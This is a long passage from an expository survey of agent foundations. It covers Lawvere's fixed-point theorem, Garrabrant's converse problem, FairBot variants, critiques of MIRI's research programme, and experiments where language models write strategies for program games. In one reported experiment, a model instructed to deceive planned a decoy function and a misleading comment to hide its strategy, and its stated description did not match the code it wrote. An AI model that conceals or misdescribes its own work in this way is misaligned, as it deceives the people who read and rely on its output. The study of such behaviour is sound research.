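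People usually apply the theorem in reverse. If B contains only 0 and 1, the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so no table can have every function among its rows, which is Cantor's theorem. Higuchi's *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2026) shows that if we allow all functions, continuous or not, a complete table exists only when B has exactly one element.

This refutation doesn't apply to Garrabrant's problem, because the problem allows only continuous functions. To rule out X in the same way, we would need a continuous function from [0,1] to itself with no fixed point, and none exists by Brouwer's theorem.

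If X did exist, the proof would show that every continuous h from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, because g is continuous whenever f and h are. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, which we proved earlier by drawing a curve across a square. The new proof would be harder, but it would connect the diagonal and topological families of fixed-point theorems, which otherwise look unrelated. Garrabrant gave this connection as a secondary reason for his question.

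The refutation does work if we replace the interval with a circle. A slight rotation of the circle has no fixed point, so by Lawvere's theorem no space X has a continuous surjection onto the continuous functions from X to the circle. Garrabrant used this to test proposed solutions, since a construction of X that would work equally well for a circle must contain a mistake.

### Why similar policies can't always have similar agents

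Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism, which would give every policy exactly one agent and give similar policies similar agents. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. With a homeomorphism, every step of Lawvere's proof would be continuous. A small change in h would make a small change in g, then in the agent a with policy g, and then in the fixed point f(a)(a). This would give us a continuous rule for choosing a fixed point of any h.

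No such rule exists. A function that Bauer and Hanson (2024) use for another purpose in *The Countable Reals* shows why. The function adds a small number x to a number y between 0 and 1, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Its only fixed point is 1 when x is slightly above 0, and 0 when x is slightly below 0. The function barely changes as x passes through 0, but its fixed point jumps from one end of the interval to the other.

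Eisenstat's argument shows that even if every continuous policy has an agent, we can't choose an agent for each policy in a continuous way, but it doesn't rule out a surjection.

### A FairBot that copies its opponent exactly

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asked for a condition stronger than surjectivity to get a better FairBot. Suppose f(a)(b) is now the probability that a cooperates with b in the prisoner's dilemma. If f is surjective, then for any agent A there is an agent A′ that treats every opponent B exactly as B treats A. A true FairBot would treat B as B treats FairBot, so A′ and A must be the same agent.

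Garrabrant calls f ubiquitous if every continuous map g from X to [0,1]^X agrees with f on at least one agent. Suppose g assigns each agent A the policy of treating every agent B as B treats A. If f is ubiquitous, some agent's policy is the one g assigns to it, so that agent is a true FairBot. A ubiquitous f is also surjective, because g can assign any chosen policy to every agent, and f must agree with g on at least one of them.

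We can also construct an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p if its opponent cooperates with probability p. When FairBot plays UnfairBot, FairBot's probability p must equal UnfairBot's probability q, and q must equal 1 − p, so both are one half. If each agent had to cooperate or defect with certainty, no pair of moves would satisfy both definitions.

The definition doesn't determine how two copies of the true FairBot treat each other, since any probability equals itself. They might always cooperate or always defect, depending on f. The FairBots that search for proofs do better here, because Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate.

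Now suppose the true FairBot meets an agent that cooperates with a probability one percentage point higher than its opponent's, up to a maximum of 100%. The only consistent result is that both always cooperate. If the agent instead aims one point lower than its opponent, both always defect. This is the same jump as before, and we needed only a pair of equations to find it. It shows that a tiny difference in generosity can switch the outcome from full cooperation to full defection, even between agents that respond continuously to each other's probabilities.

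### Attempts to find the space

In a reply to Garrabrant's post, David Simmons ruled out a large class of candidates that includes lines, spheres and the other familiar finite-dimensional spaces. He argued that f can distinguish agents only to a limited precision at any given scale. He constructed a policy that needs more precision than f provides, so no agent has that policy.

We can see the practical difficulty by counting. Suppose an agent reads the first n bits of its opponent's description and then takes one of two actions. There are 2^n possible readings and so 2^(2^n) deterministic policies, which means that specifying an arbitrary one takes 2^n bits. If agents read 20 bits of each other, some of them need descriptions more than a million bits long, of which their opponents read only 20. Simmons used a similar count to argue that building agents that can carry out every policy isn't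 feasible. This argument requires no topology and is probably more relevant to real agents than the question about infinite spaces.

Rupert McCallum first thought he had found a space with Garrabrant's property, and submitted his solution to the journal *Geometry and Topology*. Alex Mennen then pointed out a problem with it. In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) instead claims to prove that no such space exists. No journal appears to have published this paper. Higuchi lists it as a preprint, refers to its "proposed connection" between the two theorems, and does not reproduce its proofs.

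At least one step in the negative proof looks doubtful. McCallum considers a restricted collection of numbers and functions that contains everything a program can compute from its members. He needs a continuous function from [0,1] to itself, in this collection, whose fixed points all lie outside it. No such function can exist on the interval, although some exist on the square. If some fraction is a fixed point, it is in the collection. If no fraction is, a program can compute a fixed point by repeated halving, as we did for a single belief, so that point must be in the collection too. Someone may be able to repair the proof, but for now it is safer to treat the original question as open.

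McCallum also has a positive result, which uses two notions of closeness for the same set of agents. The finer one applies to the agent that acts, and the coarser one to the agent it observes. Two agents that look almost identical to an observer can then have very different policies. His agents are strings of 0s and 1s of uncountable length, and he concedes that there may be too many of them for practical use. He announced the results in *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* and suggested a version there with limits on computing time, but a correction from Mennen made that version less interesting.

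### Replacing continuity with computation

Eisenstat had already answered a related question in November 2017. He replaced continuous functions with functions that a program can compute using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The agents are then programs, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The diagonal argument shows that, without the oracle, no program can compute a table of all the computable functions that always return a value. Turing's universal machine is consistent with the argument only because some programs never return a value.

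Eisenstat used the oracle to turn any program into one that always outputs 0 or 1. If the original program already did so, the new one has the same probabilities. It works like this:

1. The new program asks whether the old one outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and tosses a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, it stops, and outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no.
3. If the coin lands tails, it asks about the midpoint of the half of the range that the answer pointed to, and continues in the same way.

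Suppose the old program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle's first four answers are yes, no, yes and yes, so the new program outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 0.7. The new program needs two tosses on average. If the old program sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers still determine a probability. Every program therefore has a complete policy, and every policy that a program can compute with the oracle appears in the table. The table is also ubiquitous, so it contains a true FairBot.

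Eisenstat derived Brouwer's theorem in any finite number of dimensions by applying Lawvere's proof to this table. He acknowledged that the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. He still thought his version was as satisfying as the topological one for studying agents.

Bauer and Hanson reached a similar result while asking whether the real numbers could be countable, meaning that a list numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on contains them all. Cantor showed that they aren't, but his proof uses either the law of excluded middle or a form of the axiom of choice. Bauer and Hanson constructed a topos, a mathematical universe with its own rules of logic, in which both principles fail and the real numbers are countable. In this universe the whole numbers can serve as X, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's in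 a few lines.

Bauer and Hanson's construction starts from a list of numbers that Joseph Miller described in 2004. If a program can compute a number from Miller's list, and gets the same number however the list is written down, that number is already on the list. Miller's proof that the list exists uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, so this route also assumes more topology than it recovers. Bauer and Hanson cite neither Garrabrant nor Eisenstat, which suggests that the mathematical question is natural even to people with no interest in agents.

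### Is it reasonable to assume that agents are continuous?

One commenter on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* objected that continuous agents can't play matching pennies perfectly. Suppose that the space of agents X contains agents that each show heads with a fixed probability, and that this probability varies continuously as we move through X. A perfect matcher switches from tails to heads as the probability passes one half, so its policy isn't continuous.

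The objection is correct, but the loss can be very small. Suppose the matcher moves steadily from always showing tails to always showing heads as its opponent's probability of heads rises from 49% to 51%. With a prize of $1, it loses at most a quarter of a cent per game on average compared with perfect play. Smoothing out the jump in the perfect policy costs little because the jump occurs only where heads and tails are equally good.

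Requiring continuity also excludes agents that are a greater loss, such as CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot isn't continuous if other agents are arbitrarily close to it. More generally, it's unclear what closeness should mean for programs, since changing one character can reverse a program's behavior. Continuity makes more sense for an agent that measures a continuous quantity. If the agent has to act after reading finitely many digits, it can't respond to differences that appear only in later ones.

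Some restriction on the agents is unavoidable, and game theorists have found the same thing for beliefs. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) discusses models in which Ann and Bob have beliefs about each other. Ann "assumes" a statement about Bob if it is true in exactly those states of Bob that she considers possible. Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler had proved that no model can contain a state for every assumption expressible in the model's own language. Abramsky and Zvesper show that this is a two-person version of Lawvere's argument, with negation as the function that has no fixed point. If the language leaves out negation, some models contain a state for every assumption that can still be expressed. Garrabrant's restriction to continuous policies has a similar purpose, since it excludes the functions that would cause a contradiction.

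Neither Eisenstat's answer nor McCallum's has changed what any decision theory recommends. A space with Garrabrant's property would spare researchers some technical work on computability, but Garrabrant suspected that reflective oracles already provided all the other benefits. Reflective oracles still work if McCallum's negative answer is right, and the later results about agents that learn to predict one another don't depend on that answer. For two particular agents, we can usually find the possible outcomes by solving a pair of equations. A reflective oracle is useful when we need one consistent set of answers for every pair of agents at once.

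## Do learned systems make the formal models irrelevant?

The agents discussed so far follow a decision procedure that somebody wrote down, which is why we can prove things about them. The AI systems most people use are learned systems. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network and a measure of success. A training process then adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until it does well by that measure. Engineers don't write down how the network should choose, and nobody can yet fully work out from the numbers how it does.

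Since at least 2017, critics have argued that theorems about ideal agents will be of little use. They differ on whether the mathematics is unnecessary for stating a problem precisely, for proving that a solution exists, or for building a real system and predicting what it will do.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers on highly reliable agent design. Some reviewers found one of the papers novel and impressive. But Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, though it called this view "particularly tentative".

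Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, published his own assessment in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 25% chance that a complete theory of ideal reasoning would apply to advanced AI, and he noted that few AI researchers supported MIRI's programme. For both reasons, he put the chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, supposing that researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected them to do a good deal of other work.

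His main evidence was that he couldn't find anyone who had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought a formal description of a real system could be true and still be useless. In theory, we may be able to describe a network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, the predictor inside AIXI, just as we can describe a cheap calculator as an approximation to arithmetic. From that description of the calculator we can work out the right answers, but not that it will fail on numbers with more than eight digits.

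Dewey preferred an approach, based largely on Paul Christiano's writing, in which people train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that humans approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorse. Christiano argued that the system wouldn't need a perfect understanding of human wishes, because even a vague one is enough to know that people don't want to be killed. If it starts out roughly right, it can correct its remaining errors by asking its users what to do and will avoid manipulating them. Dewey admitted that his arguments for this approach were loose and that it might need parts of MIRI's theory after all.

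Nate Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalising complicated hypotheses and searching through possible futures. He thought the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon gave better examples of useful basic theory. For instance, engineers often penalise large parameters in a model because this helps it with new data. If we assume in advance that the parameters follow a bell curve centred on zero, Bayes' rule leads to the same penalty, and the width of the curve determines how strong it should be. This is useful even if the model never applies Bayes' rule. Soares expected a good theory of uncertainty about unproved mathematics to help in a similar way.

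He also argued that some small mistakes are very hard to undo later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. If a program copies a long text into a short space without checking that it fits, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and attackers still exploit this. The choice has been hard to reverse, but the designers didn't need an advanced theory of text to choose differently, since storing the length was an obvious alternative.

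The example of Bayes' rule is more convincing, because it shows that a theory of ideal reasoning can help people understand a learned system. But probability theory had already proved useful in many other fields, while Soares was describing a use he hoped MIRI's theories would have one day. Dewey's argument is only about whether we need those theories to build or predict real systems. He didn't deny that they might state real problems precisely, and he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy. He also thought the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was should be put higher than 1%. He therefore supported funding some of the research, at about the scale MIRI had already reached.

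### AlphaGo and the first powerful systems

In 2018 Rohin Shah responded to Rob Bensinger's explanation of why MIRI studied decision theory. He said the explanation made sense to him, but he wasn't planning to switch to working on decision theory. He claimed with some confidence that updateless decision theory and logical induction had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, which had beaten one of the world's best Go players, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. He predicted, with less confidence, that agent foundations would have equally little to do with understanding the first powerful AI systems.

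Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, replied that people who build such programs rely heavily on older theories of the same kind, such as probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory. He thought the important question was whether the study of embedded agents can succeed as well as those theories did and then influence AI as much. Shah answered that this would prove his prediction wrong, but that it would surprise him if powerful AI came soon.

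AlphaGo isn't a good test of theories about embedded agents. Like Alexei, it plays a game with fixed rules, where it controls only its moves and needs to model only the board. Shannon's procedure for chess, applied to Go, would define a best move that doesn't depend on who the opponent is or what she expects. AlphaGo learned partly by playing against versions of itself, but it never had to work out what its decision revealed about another player's. It didn't face the problems that MIRI's theories were meant to solve, so we shouldn't expect those theories to help explain it.

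A commenter suggested that the theories might also apply because an advanced system should be hard to exploit. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can swap it to C, then to B, then back to A, and collect three pennies each time round. More capable systems should fall for this less often, and so should behave more like agents that maximise expected utility.

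Shah agreed but pointed out that the utility function might not be simple, and that the system might not calculate expected utilities. We can describe any behaviour as maximising utility if we give a value of 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to all others. So the commenter's argument rules out some foolish behaviour, but we can learn very little from it about what the system will do.

Shah's case also depended on timing. He found it plausible that people would need something like agent foundations to align systems much more powerful than humans, and also plausible that they wouldn't. But he expected the first powerful systems to be less capable than that. He thought researchers could align those directly, using what they knew about machine learning, and then use them to help solve the harder theoretical problems. He also argued that leaving the theory until later would do little harm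 if nobody could build powerful AI without it. The dangerous case is that people can build the AI without the theory but can't make it safe. Like Dewey, Shah doubted that people would need the theory to build or understand real systems, but his claim was mainly about the first powerful ones.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo raised a more basic doubt, about whether there is anything precise for a theory of intelligence to describe. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, dates his phrase "realism about rationality" to September 2018. The title includes "something like" because people also disagree about what is in dispute.

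Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a car moving at 20 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass and the two stick together, they move off at 10 metres per second (ignoring friction), regardless of the cars' other details. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a simple formula for the fitness of a particular beetle, because it depends on the beetle's genes, body and environment. Ngo described realism about rationality as the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. He doubted this because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks looks messy.

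Abram Demski replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness, and that this was no reason to stop looking for a theory of it. Biologists can't write down the fitness function of a beetle, but they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. He wanted a theory that did for agents what the theory of evolution does for animals. His argument is a good defense of the search, but it supports weaker hopes for the resulting theory. Much of evolutionary theory explains only in general why animals are the way they are, and we still have to study the animals to learn the details.

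Restating his worry later, Ngo accepted that researchers might find a good theory of intelligence but doubted that they would find it by studying perfect intelligence. He thought it would be strange to start studying evolution with an animal that lived forever and had infinitely many offspring, and he wasn't sure that "perfect fitness" even made sense. Demski partly agreed. He said that his field had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to adapt it to the physical world. Logical induction, for example, describes how a reasoner with limited time improves. He conceded that it still needs a massive amount of computing power and that reflective oracles need an infinite amount.

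Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, argued that a general theory of intelligence could be much simpler than a theory of the human brain, because it would cover all possible minds. She compared the brain to Africa. We expect fairly simple laws for how planets form continents, but no simple formula for Africa's coastline, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among many.

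Another commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The school method for multiplying two square tables of numbers with 1,024 rows takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. A cleverer method takes about 282 million but is harder to explain, and methods that are even faster for very large tables are far more complicated. Kosoy accepted that the best algorithm for intelligence might be complicated too, but replied that mathematicians could still prove how the number of steps grows with the size of the table. She hoped for similar results about intelligence.

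The disagreement here is about whether we can state the problem precisely at all. If no exact concept of ideal agency exists, the existence proofs aren't about anything. Ngo's and Kosoy's analogies don't settle this, because each of them assumes an answer about which sciences intelligence resembles. In the discussion under a 2025 essay by the agent-foundations researcher Alex Altair, Ngo said that he now endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't explain there why he had changed his mind, so this shows little more than that a leading critic no longer finds his own objection convincing.

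### How many steps from the theory to the system?

Shah agreed with Ngo's general point but thought the important question was what people can build on a theory. He believes that an imprecise theory supports only one further level. When a programmer adds two numbers in Python, she doesn't need to know how the computer stores them, because the addition practically always works. Other programmers can build on her code, and others on theirs, until they have a search engine that nobody could explain in terms of individual electrical switches. Evolutionary theory helps doctors see that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but that conclusion is only one level above the theory. Shah thought MIRI's work was at least two levels away from real systems, since it would have to change how people do machine learning, which would then have to change the AI they built.

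The number of steps matters because a useful conclusion can be lost at each one. If each step independently has a 90% chance of preserving it, the conclusion survives two steps 81% of the time and ten steps about 35% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it survives ten steps 99% of the time.

A commenter replied that errors don't have to build up like this. Transistors sometimes fail, but computers still work because their designers knew how often to expect failures and allowed for them. If three parts each give the wrong answer 1% of the time and fail independently, the majority answer is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This works only if we know roughly how wrong the lower level can be and the failures don't all have the same cause. Shah doubted that theories of rationality would come with useful limits on their errors, since even existing theories of deep learning mostly didn't.

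Demski suggested a different way to become confident, based on how people design secure computer systems. They look for a security argument that depends on very few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict exactly what an attacker will do. With three independent assumptions that are each 99% likely, the argument has a 97% chance of holding, but with thirty the chance falls to 74%. Shah answered that the assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build, and he thought it would be hard even to state them for a neural network.

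Kosoy argued that the right level of theory depends on where the danger comes from. We need mechanics if we are worried that an aircraft's wings will break, but a theory of electricity if we are worried about lightning. She thought that the danger from AI comes from Goodhart's curse, the tendency of anything that optimises an imperfect measure to find the cases where the measure is wrong, rather than from the details of hardware or training. Suppose that 1,000 designs are all equally good, and that we test each one with a random error whose typical size (standard deviation) is one point. The design that scores highest will look about 3.2 points better than it is, and this gap grows as we test more designs.

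This is a good answer to the claim that only theories about neural networks can be relevant to them, since the same thing happens whether a person, a formula or a network does the choosing. It also shows that a general model can be very simple, since the calculation needs some statistics but no logic or topology. We might need more mathematics to understand what happens when the system being tested knows about the test, but Kosoy's argument doesn't establish that.

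### Proofs about toy models

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explained why he works on the subject without running experiments. He described the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, since it is about a real phenomenon but he studies it by reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He said he couldn't experiment on powerful agents because they didn't exist yet, and that existing AI models didn't display what he was trying to understand. He also thought that he and his colleagues already had enough information about agents and needed to understand it better.

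An anonymous commenter accused such research of giving an "appearance of rigor and mathematical precision" to claims about the real world that rest on toy models. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions, not that the assumptions are true of anything, but a reader who trusts the proof may come to trust the assumptions too. The objection is to predicting what a real system will do from a theorem about a model, not to the theorem itself.

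The commenter also thought that famous successes give people too much faith in elegant mathematics, because we hear about the few abstract theories that turned out to describe the world and not about the rest. Another participant, aysja, replied that many basic scientific concepts came more from thinking than from experiments, including Einstein's relativity and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. She added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The commenter answered that scientists accepted these ideas only after testing them, and that they used tests to rule out the wrong ones.

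The history of astronomy supports both of them. An earlier participant in the debate about Ngo's essay had pointed out that people who looked for a simple rule behind the planets' movements made progress, even though their first guess, circles, was wrong. Johannes Kepler needed his belief in a simple rule to keep looking, but he also needed Tycho Brahe's observations. He gave up circles because those observations showed that his best circular model for Mars was wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

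Altair himself drew a comparison with the theory of computation, which predates modern computers. He wrote that Alan Turing had wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two commenters doubted this because Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure mathematics, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of it. If the commenters are right, the example supports him even more, because the theory became useful without anyone intending it to be.

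Still, the theory of computation had a check that agent foundations lacks. In the 1930s, several logicians defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions picked out exactly the same functions. This was strong evidence, obtained without experiments, that they had found the right concept. The main definitions of rational choice don't agree like this. Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory agrees with evidential decision theory on that problem, but with causal decision theory on the smoking lesion problem.

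Nate Showell, another commenter, compared the field to string theory because it draws conclusions from extreme cases that nobody can observe. Altair replied that this misunderstood his aim, which was to learn "what the heck is up with agency at all" rather than to produce a theory of ideal superintelligent systems. He said his theory should eventually make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after a little over three years he didn't yet have a theory to test, and it might take a few more.

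This is a reasonable answer for someone at the start of a project, but it fits awkwardly with what he wrote in *Agent foundations*. Existing models can't test a theory of a phenomenon if they don't display it. But if a general theory of agents should make predictions about these models, then experiments on them are relevant, at least once the theory exists. The same goes for humans, whom the anonymous commenter suggested as another test. Altair said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, so he isn't ignoring the problem, but other people can't judge how well he is dealing with it until he has predictions.

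Cole Wyeth, whose work on reflective oracles we described earlier, gave an example of a prediction in the same discussion. Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to predict sequences generated by randomly chosen programs. Wyeth had expected large language models to do reasonably well at it without extra training, and he reported that they apparently do. He called the connection very loose. Solomonoff induction is also a theory of prediction, dating from the 1960s, and the result doesn't show how a language model would make a choice. But it does show that people can test a theory of ideal reasoning on a learned system that nobody designed to follow it.

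### Looking back from 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, like those of 2017 but much larger. Their developers didn't start from logical induction or updateless decision theory. Anyone who expected powerful AI to need a theory of ideal reasoning first was wrong, at least for systems as capable as these, and both Dewey and Shah look like good forecasters.

Dewey should probably lower his 25% estimate that the theory will be applicable. He said that much of that chance came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the machine learning of 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave this possibility 40%, with a 47.5% chance that the theory would apply in that case and a 10% chance that it would apply otherwise, which together give his 25%. Learning that advanced AI does resemble the machine learning of 2017 should then lower his estimate to 10%.

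Developers have adopted part of Dewey's preferred alternative, and now routinely train systems on human writing and on human judgements of their answers. But he wanted people to approve of the reasoning itself, and developers also reward systems for getting the right result in tasks such as mathematics and programming, regardless of how the systems reached it. The systems then pick up their methods of reasoning as a by-product, which he hoped to avoid. We therefore can't treat their commercial success as evidence that his approach to safety works.

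Shah's idea that early AI systems could help with the theory also looks more plausible than it did. AI agents wrote most of the computer-checked proofs about program games discussed earlier, and an AI model found the gap in Critch's proof. People had posed the problem in both cases, so these results fall short of an AI system working out what agency is.

The comparison can't show that MIRI was wrong about safety, because its researchers never claimed that trained systems would run their algorithms. They started from the premise that people can build powerful AI without understanding it, which has happened. People who think the theory is unnecessary and people who think its absence is dangerous would both have expected the systems we have. To decide between them, we would need to know whether people can keep such systems under control as they become more capable, and how much a better theory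 would help.

Some of the theorems still apply to trained networks. A trained network is a program, so the diagonal argument covers it. No amount of training will let a network correctly predict every program that can run the network and do the opposite of what it predicts. The result about scoring rules also applies, because any forecaster that gets the best possible score will tend to distort its forecasts if they affect the outcome. But these results only rule out certain guarantees. A network could still be right about nearly every program that anyone wants to run.

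The more encouraging theorems, about players who learn to predict each other and programs that cooperate, don't carry over to trained networks so easily. We would have to check whether a particular network behaves enough like the agents in the proofs for the conclusion to hold. Dewey wrote that he was most likely to become more optimistic if somebody used a complete theory of reasoning to predict, explain or repair a fault in a real AI system. Researchers can try this on a trained network just as they can on any other program.

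## What have experiments shown about the decisions of learned systems?

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can now read and write computer programs. Researchers can therefore have them play program games and observe what they do, without assuming that they reason like the agents in the theorems.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict a program's moves. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. Each model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to check the predictions.

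OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, judged 87.6% of the strategies correctly. It did just as well (88.0%) when the researchers deleted the comments and the strategies' names. It still got 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't only recognising famous strategies by their labels. Weaker models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small got 79.7% when it could write out its reasoning first, but only 40.2%, worse than tossing a coin, when it had to answer at once.

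This is good evidence that models can follow code, but the task leaves out the difficulty that Löb's theorem deals with. The opponent cooperates whatever happens, so no prediction affects the result, and running the program for ten rounds gives the answer. The test needed no mathematics beyond counting correct answers.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2 write its own programs. Two copies of the model played ten stages against each other. At each stage both wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds. Before writing, each copy saw the other's program from the previous stage, and each program also received its opponent's current code when it ran. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to maximise it cooperatively, and some to deceive the other player where that would help. They ran every pairing ten times.

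One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the players moved around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gained a point for each coin she took and lost two points whenever the other player took a coin of her colour.

The programs inspected their opponent's code most at the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and most ended up as versions of tit-for-tat. The copies of the model still reacted to each other's code between stages, but the programs they then wrote relied mainly on the history of moves. Another model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as unconnected with the opponent's previous program.

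The theorems about program games didn't predict this, because they concern a game played only once, where a program can make its cooperation conditional only by reading its opponent's code. Over ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading its code. There was also no circularity between stages, since the previous stage's program is a fixed text.

One copy that was instructed to deceive planned to hide a search through its opponent's possible replies. It proposed a decoy function that would look like a simple rule, and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it then wrote contained neither, and anyone who read the code could see the search. So a model's description of its strategy can be wrong even about the program it writes next.

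The researchers used a standard equation from evolutionary biology to find out which kinds of player would spread. In this equation, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If a type makes up 20% of the population and earns 2.5 when the average is 2, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceivers.

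Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the results approximate program equilibria. That claim is too strong, because in a program equilibrium no other program would do better, and they compared only three sets of instructions given to one model.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini improved its programs by trial and error. The model read the other player's program, wrote a program in response, received the score and any error messages, and tried again. Then the players swapped roles. In three games where both players always get the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two players had to meet on a grid to collect food, the scores stayed unstable, and the researchers kept the best pair of programs found during the process.

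Their hardest payoff table shows what the method can and can't guarantee. Both players get the number in the chosen cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the column player starts with column 3. The best reply is row 3, the best reply to that is column 2, and the best reply to that is row 2. Neither player can then do better by switching alone, so exact best replies leave them with 7 each. The programs in the experiment got 11 each. Either they must have started in a good place, or it must have helped that the model could see the best cell in the table. Lin and colleagues explain Löb's theorem and FairBot as background, but their experiment doesn't use either. Their finished programs don't take the opponent's code as an input, and the players never had conflicting interests.

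### Strategies in plain English

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used no programs. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so hard that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

In Glass's game, a player called the dictator either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each player has submitted a short strategy in English, and a language model reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Glass values v units at ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's value by ln 61 − ln 31, or 0.68, and raises the recipient's by ln 31, or 3.43. A player therefore gains by sharing with five more players if that persuades one more to share in return.

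Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 ordered pairs of nine strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with its judgments on 79 pairs, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The winning strategy, Mirror, scored 59.1. It shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. The strategy that always keeps everything came last with 40.4, because only the strategy that always shares would share with it.

Mirror is much like FairBot written in English and has the same circularity. When two copies of Mirror meet, both sharing and both keeping are consistent outcomes. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but nothing in Mirror's text does so for Mirror. The language model chose to share. In a match that Glass prints in full, it compared Mirror to tit-for-tat and described sharing as the "symmetric fixed point", although keeping is one too. Glass defends the choice by arguing that whoever writes such a strategy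 evidently wants to cooperate. That is a sensible way to read English, but no theorem predicted it, and a model that interprets text differently could have chosen to keep.

Brouwer's theorem appears in the analysis. Glass imagines a population in which a strategy's share is proportional to e^(β × R), where R is its average payoff against the current population and β sets how much success matters. Since the shares also determine the payoffs, a stable population is a fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. For nine specific strategies, though, a computer got close to a fixed point within 13 repetitions of the calculation.

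The theorem also does not predict the most interesting result, which is that two populations attract others nearby when β = 20. In one, the main survivors include a strategy that punishes anyone who shares with exploiters, and the unconditional sharers die out. In the other, a strategy called Chivalry protects the unconditional sharers by treating each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. Of 2,000 random starting mixtures, 79.6% led to the first population and 20.4% to the second.

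Glass concludes that the game rewards functional decision theory over causal decision theory, because a causal reasoner would keep all the units every time. But each player in this game submits a text that other players read, and their decisions depend on what it says. A causal decision theorist can consider that effect when she chooses her text, so she has the same reason as a functional decision theorist to submit Mirror.

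### Cooperating with a similar player

These players could all inspect each other's strategies. In practice, an AI agent may know only that the other agent is similar to it, perhaps because both run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) described a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to nine language models and gave them a score for how similar the other player was. They tried eleven scores from 0% to 100%, ten times each.

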